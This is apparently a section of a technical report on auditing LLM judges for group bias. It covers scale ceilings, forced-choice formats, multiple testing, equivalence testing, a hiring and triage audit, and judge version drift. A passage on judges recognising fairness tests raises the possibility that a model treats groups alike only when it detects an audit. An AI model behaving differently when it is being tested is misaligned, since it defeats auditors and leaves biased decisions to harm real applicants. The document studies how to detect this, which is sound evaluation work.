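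Testers can extend the range somewhat before deployment by including the best work of human experts, correct solutions to problems that current systems can't solve, and answers from the strongest systems available. These cases still may not resemble the output of a later system. The effect of unfamiliar answers in Singh and colleagues' experiments suggests that equally good proofs from an expert and an AI system can cause a judge different problems.

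A developer could also test judges on past systems, as Singh and colleagues did by treating weak models as the present and stronger ones as the future. The developer would take last year's judge, set its slope on the systems of that time, and measure how much of that slope remains on this year's systems. This would estimate how quickly such judges have lost validity so far. The estimate applies to the next generation only if the gap between judge and system stays about the same, and a new judge may fail at a level that its predecessor never had to assess.

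## How an invariance test can give the wrong answer

Even with enough cases at every level of the trait, an invariance test can flag a judge that treats two groups alike or pass one that doesn't. False alarms can come from the rating scale, the response format, the number of comparisons or the choice of cases.

### When scores reach the end of the scale

Testers often want to know whether a change, such as a new prompt or a new version of the judge, affects one group more than another. The usual calculation, difference-in-differences, subtracts the change in one group's average score from the change in the other's. On a scale with a maximum, the result can differ from zero even if the new prompt or version affected everyone equally.

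Suppose a new version of an essay judge is one point more lenient towards every essay but can't give more than 5.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Old scores | Half 4, half 5 | Half 2, half 3 |
| New scores if the scale had no limit | Half 5, half 6 | Half 3, half 4 |
| New scores on the real scale | All 5 | Half 3, half 4 |
| Change in the average | +0.5 | +1.0 |

The new version seems to favour group B by half a point, although it became equally lenient towards both groups. Scoring more essays would only make this false result more statistically significant.

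*Efficient Inference for Distributional Treatment Effects with Partially Observed Outcomes* (2026) compares the share of ratings at or below each point on the scale, which doesn't depend on the numbers attached to the ratings. But these shares can mislead too. In the example, the share of essays rated 5 rises by 50 percentage points only in group A, while the share rated at least 4 rises by 50 points only in group B, so the new version seems to favour a different group at each cutoff. *Difference-in-Differences for Ordinal Outcomes* (2020) points out that splitting the ratings at one threshold estimates only one of several possible effects.

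A Tobit model treats a 5 as "5 or more" and a 1 as "1 or less", then estimates the change on an unlimited scale. *The As-If Machine* (2026) used one to check survey experiments on attitudes to policy risks. In the second experiment, the intervention raised the share of people choosing the top answer by 7 to 11 percentage points on every question, and the Tobit estimates were larger than those from ordinary regression. The Tobit model assumes normally distributed errors, and an ordered logit or probit model usually suits whole-number ratings better. None of these models can measure the change in group A, because a three-point shift would also have given every essay a 5. The tester would need weaker essays from group A or a criterion on which a 5 is harder to get.

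Flagging rates are also bounded between 0% and 100%. If a new safety classifier doubles the odds of a flag in both groups, the rate might rise from 50% to 67% in one and from 90% to 95% in the other. The difference-in-differences is 12 percentage points, but the odds ratio is 2 in both groups. *Difference in Differences, Ratio in Ratios, and Ratio in Odds Ratios* (Lee and Lee, 2025) reviews such problems and recommends estimators based on logit and Poisson models.

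Odds aren't automatically the right scale either, so it helps to repeat the calculation on several scales. *Recipe-Matching, Not Equivalence* (2026) did this for a model whose accuracy rose from 17% to 62% on a benchmark's easy questions but only from 57% to 66% on real data. The benchmark gain was larger in percentage points, log odds and the proportion of errors removed, but the share of the gain that failed to carry over was 79% in points and 60% in errors removed. *Measuring the unmeasurable?* (2025) found a similar pattern after re-estimating more than 30,000 results from survey research. Mildly uneven use of the rating scale rarely changed an effect's direction, but it made significance tests and comparisons of effect size unreliable.

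A judge can also limit its own scores by avoiding part of the scale. *CoMPASS* (2026) used two LLM judges to score how far chatbots encourage one-sided emotional attachment. Judge B rarely gave a 0, so its average for the control conversations was 1.21, compared with 0.29 for judge A. The judges ranked the chatbots almost identically, but in one set of 24 planned comparisons with the controls, 22 were significant with judge A's scores and only 12 with judge B's.

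For two Claude models, judge B's scores reversed the effects. Avoiding zeros would normally shrink a difference rather than reverse it, so judge B probably also interpreted the rubric differently. The paper's likely explanation is that judge B applied a clause about context to all seven behaviours it scored, although the clause was meant for only some of them.

### When the judge has to choose

Forbidding ties can turn a negligible preference into a large gap in selection rates. *Beyond the Name* (Chen and Xiao, 2026) gave nine open-weight models pairs of résumés that differed only in a section on interests and community activities. When the models had to choose, candidates from some ethnic groups appeared to be selected 0.39 times as often as Anglo candidates. When the prompt allowed ties, seven of the nine models declared a tie in at least 94% of pairs. In separate scoring, the average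 difference between minority and Anglo candidates was less than 0.13 points out of 100.

Chen and Xiao call the 0.39 ratio spurious and attribute it to the format, including a strong preference for whichever résumé came first. But their main comparisons showed every pair in both orders, which should cancel that preference, so a slight but consistent preference for some content may remain. This content preference could matter if a deployed judge has to choose between near-equal candidates, so the tester should use the same format as the real decision.

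### Many comparisons and different cases

With 36 independent comparisons and no real differences, a 5% significance level produces 1.8 false alarms on average, and the chance of at least one is 84%. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure limits the expected share of false alarms among the results it flags. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest k for which the kth p-value is at most 0.05 × k / 36, and flags the k comparisons with the smallest p-values. If only one comparison stands out, the procedure flags it only if its p-value is about .0014 or less.

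*Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?* (2026) shows why an isolated result needs checking. The study looked for types of content associated with DIF between model families. The largest difference, based on one annotator's labels, was 9.6 percentage points for spatial or temporal content. It wasn't significant after correction, and it was only 0.8 points with a second annotator's labels.

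No statistical correction helps if the groups contain different cases. *The Test Oracle Problem in Synthetic LLM-as-Judge Corpora* (2026) describes a test of judges in Turkish and English that used model-written false answers. A limit on the length of the judges' output also applied to the models writing the answers, and it cut one model's false answers to a few words. This produced a statistically robust difference of 32 percentage points between the languages. Comparing answer lengths by language and source, and reading a few answers from each, would be a quick way to catch such an error.

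*The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026) reports a similar problem in part of its own audit of hiring decisions. The researchers reworded the instructions and reran a subset of applications with names that signalled race. Under one new wording, applications averaged 3.01 with Black names and 3.43 with White names. But the schedule for assigning names had given the Black names weaker applications, which already averaged 0.43 points lower under the original wording. After the researchers gave every application the same mix of names, the averages were 3.23 with Black names and 3.17 with White names.

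### Judges that respond to too little

A judge that gives a 4 to almost every essay will show little difference between groups because it shows little difference between essays. Chen, Chen and colleagues' study of scientific claims offers a way to detect this. Chen and colleagues require a valid judge to meet two conditions:

J(x) = J(x′) if the edit leaves the correct verdict unchanged

J(x) ≠ J(x′) if the edit changes the correct verdict

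J is the judge's verdict, x is the original text and x′ is the edited text. Stability is how often the judge meets the first condition, and responsiveness is how often it meets the second. A judge that always gives the same verdict has a stability of 1 and a responsiveness of 0, while one that changes its verdict after every edit has a stability of 0 and a responsiveness of 1. The two measures average 0.5 for both judges, so their average can't distinguish them.

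A judge's cutoff affects both its stability and its responsiveness. The researchers therefore asked for graded verdicts and set the cutoffs themselves, to compare judges at a stability of at least 0.90. At those cutoffs, stability averaged 0.945 and responsiveness averaged 0.319, but responsiveness varied with the type of edit.

| Edit | Should the verdict change? | How often it changed |
|---|---|---|
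| Change the formatting | No | 2.9% |
| Reorder the clauses | No | 8.4% |
| Strengthen a quantifier, such as "some" to "all" | Yes | 44.5% |
| Remove the conditions under which a result held | Yes | 37.9% |
| Remove a hedge, such as "may" | Yes | 21.0% |

All seven judges responded more often to edits that made a claim cover more situations than to edits that made it more certain. People could see both kinds of change. Three annotators, who didn't know which sentence had been edited, agreed with one another on about 89% of each kind.

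The 0.319 only roughly measures what the judges detected, because an edit that moved the graded verdict without pushing it across the cutoff counted as no response, while a verdict change in the wrong direction counted as a response. The 0.945 doesn't cover edits for length, because the annotators disagreed too often about whether the added words changed a claim's meaning.

A tester should make both kinds of edit in every group. Suppose a judge's stability is 95% in both English and Swahili, but it responds to 60% of substantive edits in English and only 20% in Swahili. A test of stability alone would miss this difference. For factual questions, the known right and wrong answers that Guerra and colleagues used can serve the same purpose as substantive edits. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) recommends running a fixed set of cases through each new version of a judge and withholding the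 version if its scores no longer separate the cases.

### When a non-significant result means little

A non-significant difference may only mean that the test had too little data. Suppose a tester wants to rule out a bias of 0.1 points in either direction, and two tests both estimate the bias at 0.02, with standard errors of 0.04 and 0.10. Neither result is significant, but only the first test rules out a bias of 0.1. Its 90% confidence interval runs from −0.05 to 0.09, while the second test's runs from −0.14 to 0.18.

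In an equivalence test, the tester chooses a margin in advance, based on the smallest bias that would affect the decision, and concludes that any bias is smaller than this only if the whole 90% confidence interval for the bias lies within the margin. The interval is 90% because the method combines two one-sided tests at the 5% level, one for each direction. If scores have a standard deviation of 1 point, an 80% chance of showing equivalence within 0.1 points requires about 1,700 texts per group, even if the judge has no bias.

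*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) tested whether drift in its judge had affected models at some stages of training more than others. The test found no significant difference (p = .833) across 31,980 judgments, but according to the paper it had limited power to detect small effects. Paired comparisons can also have too little data. In one comparison in *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026), detecting a 5-point difference between two similar versions of an AI agent would have required 778 verified tasks, more than the benchmark contained.

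A test can also miss a bias by comparing it with the noise in a single score. Suppose a label adds 0.1 points, and the difference between two scores of the same text has a standard deviation of 0.7. The bias would be undetectable in one pair, but it would be almost three times the standard error of the average over 400 pairs, which is 0.035. *Do MLLM Judges Judge the Edit?* (2026) therefore tests both whether score changes exceed the judge's usual variation and whether they consistently go in one direction.

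Testers can also add a disparity of known size to the data, for example by subtracting 0.1 points from one group's scores, and check whether the analysis recovers it. If the estimated gap barely changes or its interval still includes zero, the test can't rule out a real bias of that size.

### An audit of hiring, lending and medical triage

Vohra and Ravikiran's full audit used both methods. It followed up on Lukk's charitable aid benchmark, in which models favoured minority applicants when rating requests one at a time but penalised some of them when ranking requests side by side. The audit tested whether the same reversal occurred in hiring, lending and emergency triage.

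The study used 12 applications or patient descriptions in each area and attached 40 pairs of names that signalled race and gender. Five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, rated each case from 1 to 5, made a yes-or-no decision about it, and ranked sets of four cases, with ties allowed. The study made 40,726 requests.

None of the 36 planned comparisons was significant after correction for multiple testing. The main test was whether the treatment of Black applicants in hiring reversed between rating and ranking. The estimate was +0.01 standard deviations, with a 95% interval from −0.15 to +0.17. That interval includes a reversal as large as Lukk's, so this result alone is weak evidence against a reversal.

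The equivalence tests are stronger. For ratings, the margin was 0.090 points, the advantage Lukk had found for Black applicants. In hiring, Black names raised scores by 0.047 points, and the test's upper bound on this advantage was 0.084, which rules out an effect as large as Lukk's but not one slightly smaller.

In lending, the advantage was 0.045 points, with a 95% interval from 0.016 to 0.074. That would be clearly significant as a single test, but it isn't after correcting for 36 comparisons. The correction prevents false alarms, but it may also have caused the test to miss a small advantage for Black applicants in both areas. Vohra and Ravikiran acknowledge this possibility and don't describe the effect as zero.

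For rankings, the first sample was too small to rule out the largest disparity Lukk had found, 0.067 positions. After seeing that result, the researchers added 600 sets of four applications to the original 150. The larger sample ruled out a penalty for Black applicants in hiring larger than 0.052 positions. In lending and triage, the smallest effects the rankings could reliably detect were 0.132 and 0.232 positions, so a penalty of 0.067 could have gone unnoticed.

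The researchers also planted disparities in the triage rankings.

| Planted disparity | Recovered | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.03 | −0.12 to 0.17 |
| 0.10 | 0.08 | −0.07 to 0.22 |
| 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.14 to 0.25 |
| 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.33 to 0.62 |

The analysis reliably detected the two larger planted disparities but not the smaller ones, which are closer to the size in dispute. Planting a disparity in the rankings also tests only the analysis, not whether the test cases would have revealed a bias in the model.

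Being listed first improved an application's rank by 0.11 positions, or 0.094 standard deviations, compared with 0.049 for the largest apparent demographic effect of the names. The difference between the two effects could be due to chance, so the study doesn't establish that position matters more. The study put each group in each position equally often so that the position effect wouldn't be mistaken for a racial one.

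### When the judge recognises the test

Some of the sets contained one application under four names, each signalling a different race. The models judged the four versions equal in every one of these sets. In a separate session, the models were asked to choose the most likely purpose of the request from a list, and they always chose a fairness test. When they answered in their own words, they identified a fairness test 89% of the time.

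If a model treats groups alike only when it recognises a test, it would pass the audit and still be biased in use. The ties don't show that this happened, because the models also tied every set of applications that were identical except for a hobby or neighbourhood, and described those as fairness tests just as often. Recognition and identical content always occurred together, so the study can't show which caused the ties. The models may have just followed the instruction that equal applications could share a rank, so the ties are weak evidence of how they rank applications with different content.

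Vohra and Ravikiran therefore based their ranking results on disguised sets, in which the applications also differed in quality. When asked to describe the purpose of these sets in their own words, the models identified only 2% as fairness tests. When given a list of possible purposes, they chose "fairness test" for 70%, but also for 74% of placebo sets with no racial contrast. Including "fairness test" in the list seems to have prompted the models to choose it, so testers should ask an open question first and include placebo cases.

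### Limits on what a passed test covers

The audit signaled group membership only through names, which can also suggest social class. The researchers didn't measure how clearly each model associated the names with race. The results may not apply to dialect or explicit statements of identity. Other résumé details can also reveal a person's background. In Chen and Xiao's study, models identified the intended ethnic group for 76% of résumés from descriptions of interests and community activities, with the listed languages held constant. The audit also used a small number of synthetic applications and short prompts, mostly with the models' reasoning turned off.

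A result can also go out of date. Facchini (2026), in *Auditing a Moving Target*, tested models from five providers three times over 13 months on decisions about investing in startups whose founders differed only in gender, origin and university. A model with the same name a year later had a significantly different pattern of bias. Newer models carried over the bias of those they replaced, but its size and form changed.

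### Failures, symptoms and checks

| Failure | Symptom | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Scores reach the end of the scale | One group's scores bunch at an end, or different cutoffs give opposite results | Use an ordered or Tobit model, and add cases away from the limit |
| A forced choice magnifies a tiny preference | The gap almost disappears when ties are allowed | Allow ties, and show each pair in both orders |
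| Many comparisons produce chance findings | An isolated difference doesn't recur | Correct for multiple testing, and repeat on new cases |
| Groups contain different cases | The groups' cases already differ in quality, length or source | Give every group the same cases, or match them on a reference measure |
| The judge responds to too little | Stability is high, but scores barely vary with quality | Make substantive edits in every group |
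| The test is too weak | A non-significant result has a wide interval | Set an equivalence margin, and plant disparities of that size |
| The judge recognises the test | Obvious and disguised tests give different results | Use disguised and placebo cases |
| The test uses only one group signal | The judge passes with names but fails with dialect | Test each signal the judge will see in use |
| The result is out of date | Scores for a fixed set of cases change | Repeat the test regularly and after every known update |
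| Human raters share the judge's bias | A different kind of rater disagrees with both | Use two reference measures likely to have different errors |
| The anchors are biased | Results change with the choice of anchor | Use outside evidence to choose anchors, and compare several sets |
| The slope flattens on every criterion | The model fits well, but experts distinguish strong cases better than the judge does | Have the judge and experts compare pairs of strong cases |

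## Deciding whether to deploy, correct or reject the judge

A test may show that a judge scores grammar 0.6 points too low for one group. Before acting on that, a developer needs to know how many decisions the bias would change.

### From a biased criterion to wrong decisions

The essay judge from the factor analysis example scores each essay by averaging four criteria, so its grammar penalty lowers the focal group's mean score by 0.15 points. With a trait variance of 1 and an error variance of 0.36 on each criterion, essay scores have a standard deviation of √(0.8² + 0.36/4), or 0.85. The table shows the penalty's effect at three cutoffs if the two groups' essays are equally good and scores are normally distributed.

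| Cutoff | Reference group passing | Focal group passing | Focal group's passes lost to the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | 72.1% | 65.9% | 9% |
| 4.0 | 27.9% | 22.3% | 20% |
| 4.5 | 12.1% | 8.9% | 26% |

A seemingly trivial penalty can therefore reduce a group's places at a selective school by a fifth. If the school also required a minimum score on each criterion, the full 0.6-point penalty on grammar would count against the group.

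The penalty also affects rankings. An essay that fair scoring would place 50th among 1,000 reference-group essays would come about 71st. Developers usually rank AI systems by their average scores. If one system is 0.10 points better than another and the judge takes 0.15 points off the better system's answers, the judge will rank the worse system first, however many answers it scores.

The developer can decide how much bias to tolerate by working backwards from its effect on pass rates. Suppose the school will accept a loss of at most 2 percentage points in the focal group's pass rate at a cutoff of 4. That allows a bias of about 0.05 points in the average score, or 0.2 points on a single criterion. The developer should set the 0.05 as the margin for the equivalence test before seeing the results.

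General effect-size conventions are a poor substitute for judging how much bias is acceptable in a particular use. Sočan marks the range in which equal scores correspond to trait levels less than 0.2 standard deviations apart, the usual convention for a small effect. The grammar penalty, at about 0.16 standard deviations, would fall below that threshold, although it reduces the group's passes by a fifth at a cutoff of 4.

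### Is invariance required at all?

The standard view requires scalar invariance before comparing two groups' average scores, because unequal intercepts mix differences in scoring with differences in the trait. Leitgöb and colleagues go further and call invariance a guarantee that the measures are comparable. Tse, Lai and Zhang support invariance testing, but their *Does strict invariance matter?* (2023) shows that the standard rule holds only partly for ratings in ordered categories. On a 1-to-5 scale, for example, random errors can lower an excellent essay's score but can't raise it above 5. So if the judge scores one group's excellent essays less consistently, that group can get a lower average even when loadings and thresholds are equal.

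The critics mostly study surveys that compare countries. In *Non-Invariance?*, Welzel, Brunkert and colleagues (2021) argue that much non-invariance has an arithmetic cause. If nearly everyone in a country chooses answers at one end of the scale, the answers can vary little, so the correlations between questions differ from those in other countries even if people understand the questions in the same way. *Against the Mainstream*, their reply to objections, offers a mathematical proof of this. The critics propose checking instead whether countries' averages relate to outside variables as theory predicts.

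In *Why Measurement Invariance is Important in Comparative Research*, Meuleman, Żółtak and colleagues (2022) reply that factor models for ordered categories can handle answers near the ends of a scale. They also object that the outside check already assumes comparable scores. Suppose a judge underrates Swahili answers, and a badly translated survey also understates Swahili speakers' satisfaction. The two measures would agree, but both would wrongly show that the Swahili answers are worse.

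The critics' most detailed example is the General System Justification Scale, eight questions about whether a person's society is fair. Answers from 30 countries failed the scalar test, and the alignment method classed 52% of the parameters as non-invariant, about twice the conventional limit of 25%. Yet countries' raw averages correlated at .60 with the World Bank's indicators of good government. Alignment weakened that correlation and shrank the standard deviation of the country averages from 0.70 to 0.14. The critics argue that it removed real differences between societies.

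A correlation of .60 is good evidence that the averages contain real information, but it is weak evidence about any one country. India's average was high although its indicators were poor. Indians may really see their society as fairer, or they may use the answer scale differently, and the correlation can't show which.

Robitzsch and Lüdtke also reject the requirement. According to Bratt (2025) in *Benefits of a Pragmatic Approach*, they object to letting a statistical test replace the harder task of showing that a measure is equivalent across groups. If some criteria work differently across groups, the size of the gap depends on how much weight each criterion gets, which can't be determined from the scores alone. Partial invariance in effect gives the deviating criteria no weight, while a simple average weights all criteria equally. On this view, a school with good reasons for including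 grammar shouldn't drop it just because it failed a statistical test.

Bratt takes a middle position, using questions about trust that 546,954 people in 39 European countries answered between 2002 and 2024. The questions failed the scalar test across countries, but countries' simple averages still correlated at .98 or higher with scores that the alignment method had adjusted for non-invariance. The two methods also usually agreed on changes within a country over time, but for political trust the correlation was .904 in the United Kingdom and only .786 in Belgium. Simple averages also gave confidence intervals that were too narrow compared with those from alignment.

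The same data include a known failure of comparability. During the pandemic, nine of the 31 countries in one survey round replaced interviewers with questionnaires that people filled in themselves. Reported trust fell sharply in those countries, then recovered in the next round. The invariance test did not detect the problem. The share of non-invariant parameters for political trust was lower in that round (18%) than in the rounds before and after it (27% and 23%). If the change in survey method lowered all the answers together, it would have looked like a real fall in trust, just as the same penalty on every criterion looks like a true group difference.

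### Blocking, ranking and rewarding

The dispute over routine invariance testing matters least when a judge makes decisions about individuals, such as blocking posts or failing essays. The critics generally accept invariance testing as a standard for selecting individuals, which is what psychometricians developed it for. Bratt also advises against extending the case for simple averages to individual scores. A platform needs evidence that its classifier treats equally harmful posts alike near the cutoff, because a strong correlation between its average scores and another measure can't justify wrongly removing a post.

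The critics have a stronger case when a judge ranks groups or AI systems by their averages. A small failure of invariance may leave the order unchanged, and a developer who discarded the ranking would lose useful information. But the developer should compare each system's average with a reference measure instead of relying on one correlation across all of them. Bratt warns that even a correlation of .98 can hide a large error for one or two countries, and it could also hide that the judge badly underrates one system.

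Unequal average rewards across groups may be harmless in a reward model, since methods such as GRPO compare only answers to the same prompt. But a good correlation with human ratings on existing answers is less reassuring for a reward model than for a judge used for ranking, because training favors answers that the reward model overrates, including kinds that were rare in the test. The developer should check how well the model ranks answers to the same prompt in each group, and repeat the check on answers from later stages of training.

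### Repairs and their costs

The simplest repair is to drop the biased criterion. Without grammar, the essay judge would treat the two groups alike, but the trait would account for 84% of the variance in its average score, down from 88%, and the score would no longer cover grammar. Dropping items on statistical grounds alone can also remove some of the best. An earlier analysis of the system justification scale excluded two questions, partly for non-invariance. One of them, about whether society needs radical restructuring, correlated at .72 with the governance indicators, more strongly than the full scale did.

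Rewriting the criterion can preserve more of the construct. If the judge penalises dialect forms that the school doesn't regard as errors, the rubric can list those forms as acceptable. The judge then needs retesting, preferably on new essays, because the developer will have chosen the new wording to suit the old ones.

Partial invariance leaves the writers' scores unchanged. With three or more groups, it can also make comparisons inconsistent. If grammar works differently only in Swahili and organisation only in Hindi, comparing English with Swahili leaves out grammar, while comparing English with Hindi leaves out organisation. The two comparisons therefore measure slightly different kinds of writing quality.

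The school could instead add 0.15 points to every focal-group essay. This would exactly offset a uniform penalty, but the school would have to know each writer's group and defend treating identical scores differently. It also wouldn't help if the judge was worse at telling good essays from bad ones in that group. In the study of Brazilian essays, even a well-estimated correction for a judge's average strictness left most of its disagreement with human marks in place.

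Human review can change individual decisions without using group labels. If people re-marked every essay within 0.15 points of the cutoff of 4, they would see about 11% of all essays, including every focal-group essay that the penalty had pushed just below the cutoff. The school would have to pay for that marking, and the reviewers must not share the judge's bias or see its scores.

### When a shared correction reverses a comparison

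A developer may only need accurate averages, such as the share of each system's answers that are correct. People can label a sample of answers and use it to estimate two properties of the judge. Its sensitivity is the share of correct answers it accepts, and its specificity is the share of wrong answers it rejects. The Rogan–Gladen formula, which comes from medical screening, then corrects the judge's overall acceptance rate:

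true share correct = (share accepted + specificity − 1) / J

J = sensitivity + specificity − 1

J is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that accepts right and wrong answers equally often. To save on labels, a developer might estimate these error rates on one system's answers and apply them to another's. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that this can be worse than no correction. In the following example, the judge accepts a smaller share of system A's correct answers than of the other system's, perhaps because of A's style.

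| | System A | System B | A minus B |
|---|---|---|---|
| True share correct | 80% | 75% | +5 points |
| Correct answers accepted | 80% | 95% | |
| Wrong answers rejected | 60% | 60% | |
| All answers accepted | 72% | 81.3% | −9.3 points |
| Corrected with B's error rates | 58.2% | 75% | −16.8 points |
| Corrected with each system's own error rates | 80% | 75% | +5 points |

The raw scores already put the systems in the wrong order. The shared correction divides the raw gap by B's J of 0.55, which nearly doubles that gap. A lower J would widen it further. The same thing happens if a developer measures a judge's error rates in English and applies them to Swahili.

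Fiedler found such a reversal with two small models' answers to biology questions. Gemma 3 12B was right 4.8 percentage points more often than Qwen 2.5 7B, but it scored 12.7 points lower than Qwen on the raw verdicts of the judge, Mistral Large. When both models' scores were corrected using the judge's error rates on Qwen's answers, Gemma was 33.0 points behind, with a 95% interval from 19.4 to 49.3. An evaluator who saw only the corrected scores would have confidently concluded that Qwen was more accurate.

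The judge accepted 99% of Qwen's correct answers but only 75% of Gemma 3's. A second judge, Gemma 4 31B, also accepted 75% of Gemma 3's, which suggests that something about the answers caused the gap. Both judges saw the models' reasoning with the final answer removed and had to decide whether it was accurate and sufficient. If Gemma 3 often reached the right answer with little explanation, the judges may have followed their instructions correctly but measured something other than the accuracy that Fiedler used as the standard.

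Separate error rates removed the confident reversal but didn't solve the problem. For Gemma 3, J was only 0.09, so dividing by it made the estimate extremely unstable. The corrected gap was −0.2 points, with an interval from −63.5 to +52.8. A method called PPI++ did better. It starts from the human-labelled sample and makes a limited adjustment:

estimate = share correct in the human sample + λ × (share the judge accepts overall − share it accepts in the human sample)

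PPI++ makes λ small when the judge is poor, so the estimate then depends mostly on the human labels. It correctly put Gemma 3 ahead, but it estimated the lead at 14.9 points, and its interval of 5.9 to 23.7 excluded the true lead of 4.8. For judges this poor, Fiedler recommends making a weaker claim rather than looking for a better formula.

Finding no significant difference in J between two systems isn't enough to justify using the same correction for both. On maths questions, the two models were almost equally accurate and the interval for the difference in J included zero, but the shared correction still put Gemma 3 a statistically significant 8.9 points behind. Measuring error rates separately for each system doubles the labelling in a two-system comparison, and a judge working in 30 languages would need a separate labelled sample for each.

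Some newer estimators are designed to reduce that cost. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) estimates a system's failure rate and the judge's error rates together, keeping the error rates within a range based on the human labels. A stratified version groups the cases by the judge's confidence and estimates error rates separately for each group. Its mean squared error was up to about 30% lower than that of the best alternative, with the largest gains when labels were scarce. A developer could group the cases by language instead. But the method allows some bias to reduce random error, so the developer would need to check that the bias didn't fall mainly on one language.

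Doubly robust estimators address a different problem, in which the test sample doesn't resemble the population the system will serve. In *Doubly-Robust LLM-as-a-Judge*, Guerdan, Whitehouse and colleagues (2026) have an LLM judge imitate raters with particular demographic characteristics. One statistical model predicts human ratings from these imitated ratings, and another reweights the sample to match the target population. The final estimate is valid if either model is good enough, but may not be if both are poor.

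All of these methods correct averages. They can improve a leaderboard or an estimate of how often a chatbot fails, but they don't identify which posts a classifier wrongly removed.

### A release gate for an automated grader

In July 2026, Assuncao (2026), in *Subgroup-Blind DIF Harness for LLM Judges*, described a procedure for deciding whether a school can use an LLM grader. Its concern is that a grader may undervalue answers in African American English, answers by people learning English, or answers that reach a correct conclusion by an unusual route. The procedure has five steps:

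1. The grader scores every answer exactly as it would in use, with no access to group labels.
2. The tester adds the group labels afterwards from a separate table.
3. The tester compares answers that people rated as equally competent, calculates the standardization index, and sorts the results into classes A, B and C. Only differences that disadvantage the focal group count.
4. The grader scores pairs of equally competent answers in different styles, and the focal answer must not score lower by more than a set tolerance.
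5. Nobody can approve the grader unless people labelled the evidence, the pairs are real, no check has raised a flag, and the grader has passed the paired test.

Assuncao's summary gives no results or numerical tolerances, so it doesn't show that this design works. Withholding the labels also avoids the fairness and legal problems of a grader that adjusts its scores by group. The last step addresses a common weakness, since several dialect studies relied on machine translations that no native speaker had checked. However, real pairs are expensive to collect, and people still have to decide whether the two answers in each pair are equally good.

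Two of the rules could cause problems. Counting only adverse differences would let through a grader that is too generous to the focal group, which might promote students who aren't ready. Requiring no flags may also reward small samples, because under the ETS rules a difference that isn't statistically significant falls into the negligible class A. A school could pass a biased grader by testing too few answers. The gate would be stronger if the whole confidence interval for the bias had to lie within the tolerance. The developer could then decide as follows:

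| Result for a group | Decision |
|---|---|
| The whole interval lies within the tolerance | Deploy the judge for that group |
| The interval lies partly outside the tolerance | Test more cases, and have people make the decisions in the meantime |
| The whole interval lies outside the tolerance, and the bias is similar at every trait level | Repair the judge and test it on new cases |
| The judge separates good cases from bad ones much less well in this group | Reject the judge for that group |

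### When the judge changes

A passing result applies only to the judge that was tested. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, July 2026) compared four sizes of Qwen3 and four successive releases of MiniMax's M2 models as judges on four sets of human judgments. Only two of the 18 comparisons between neighbouring sizes or releases showed a reliable gain in accuracy. Both were between the two smallest Qwen3 models, with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. On one of the datasets, accuracy rose from 46% to 62%.

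Larger judges weren't more accurate on every dataset. Accuracy on general chat comparisons rose from 62.5% with the smallest Qwen3 model to 68.8% with the largest, but accuracy on technical answers fell from 59.5% to 53.0%, although the technical set had only 200 examples. A developer who upgraded because of the chat results could have made a judge of technical answers less accurate.

MiniMax's releases may have given different verdicts even though no change in accuracy between them was significant. If a new judge got 20 more answers right out of 900 in English and 20 more wrong out of 100 in Swahili, its overall accuracy would be unchanged, and the significance test that Yang and colleagues used would show no difference. But its accuracy in Swahili would have fallen by 20 percentage points. Their study compared datasets rather than groups of writers, so it doesn't show how often this happens.

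Known biases also persisted in the stronger judges. Reversing the order of two answers changed 32% of the smallest Qwen3 model's verdicts and 12% to 15% of the MiniMax models' verdicts, with the newest MiniMax release at the top of that range (14.7%). Taking a majority vote among five runs of the smallest Qwen3 model raised its accuracy only from 46.3% to 48.2%, because the runs made nearly the same errors.

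Changes in the software around a judge can look like changes in the judge. When Yang and colleagues had pairs of judges debate their verdicts, accuracy rose by up to 32 points. But the program recorded any unreadable first verdict as a vote for answer A, and it didn't save the original responses. Some of the apparent gain could therefore have come from the program being able to read later verdicts more easily. The researchers recommend keeping the raw outputs, a record of which ones the program could read, and every intermediate verdict.

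Before replacing a judge, the developer can run the old and new versions on the same human-rated cases from every group. The new judge's bias has to be within the original tolerance, not just close to the old judge's. With a tolerance of 0.05 points, three updates that each added 0.03 points of bias would all pass if each were compared only with the previous version, but together they would add 0.09. The same check applies when the developer changes the prompt or cutoff.

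This retesting costs less than the first test because, as Fiedler points out, human labels remain usable when the judge changes. The developer only has to run the new judge on the labelled answers and calculate its error rates. If the systems or writers change instead, the labelled answers may no longer represent those the judge will evaluate, and people will have to label new ones.
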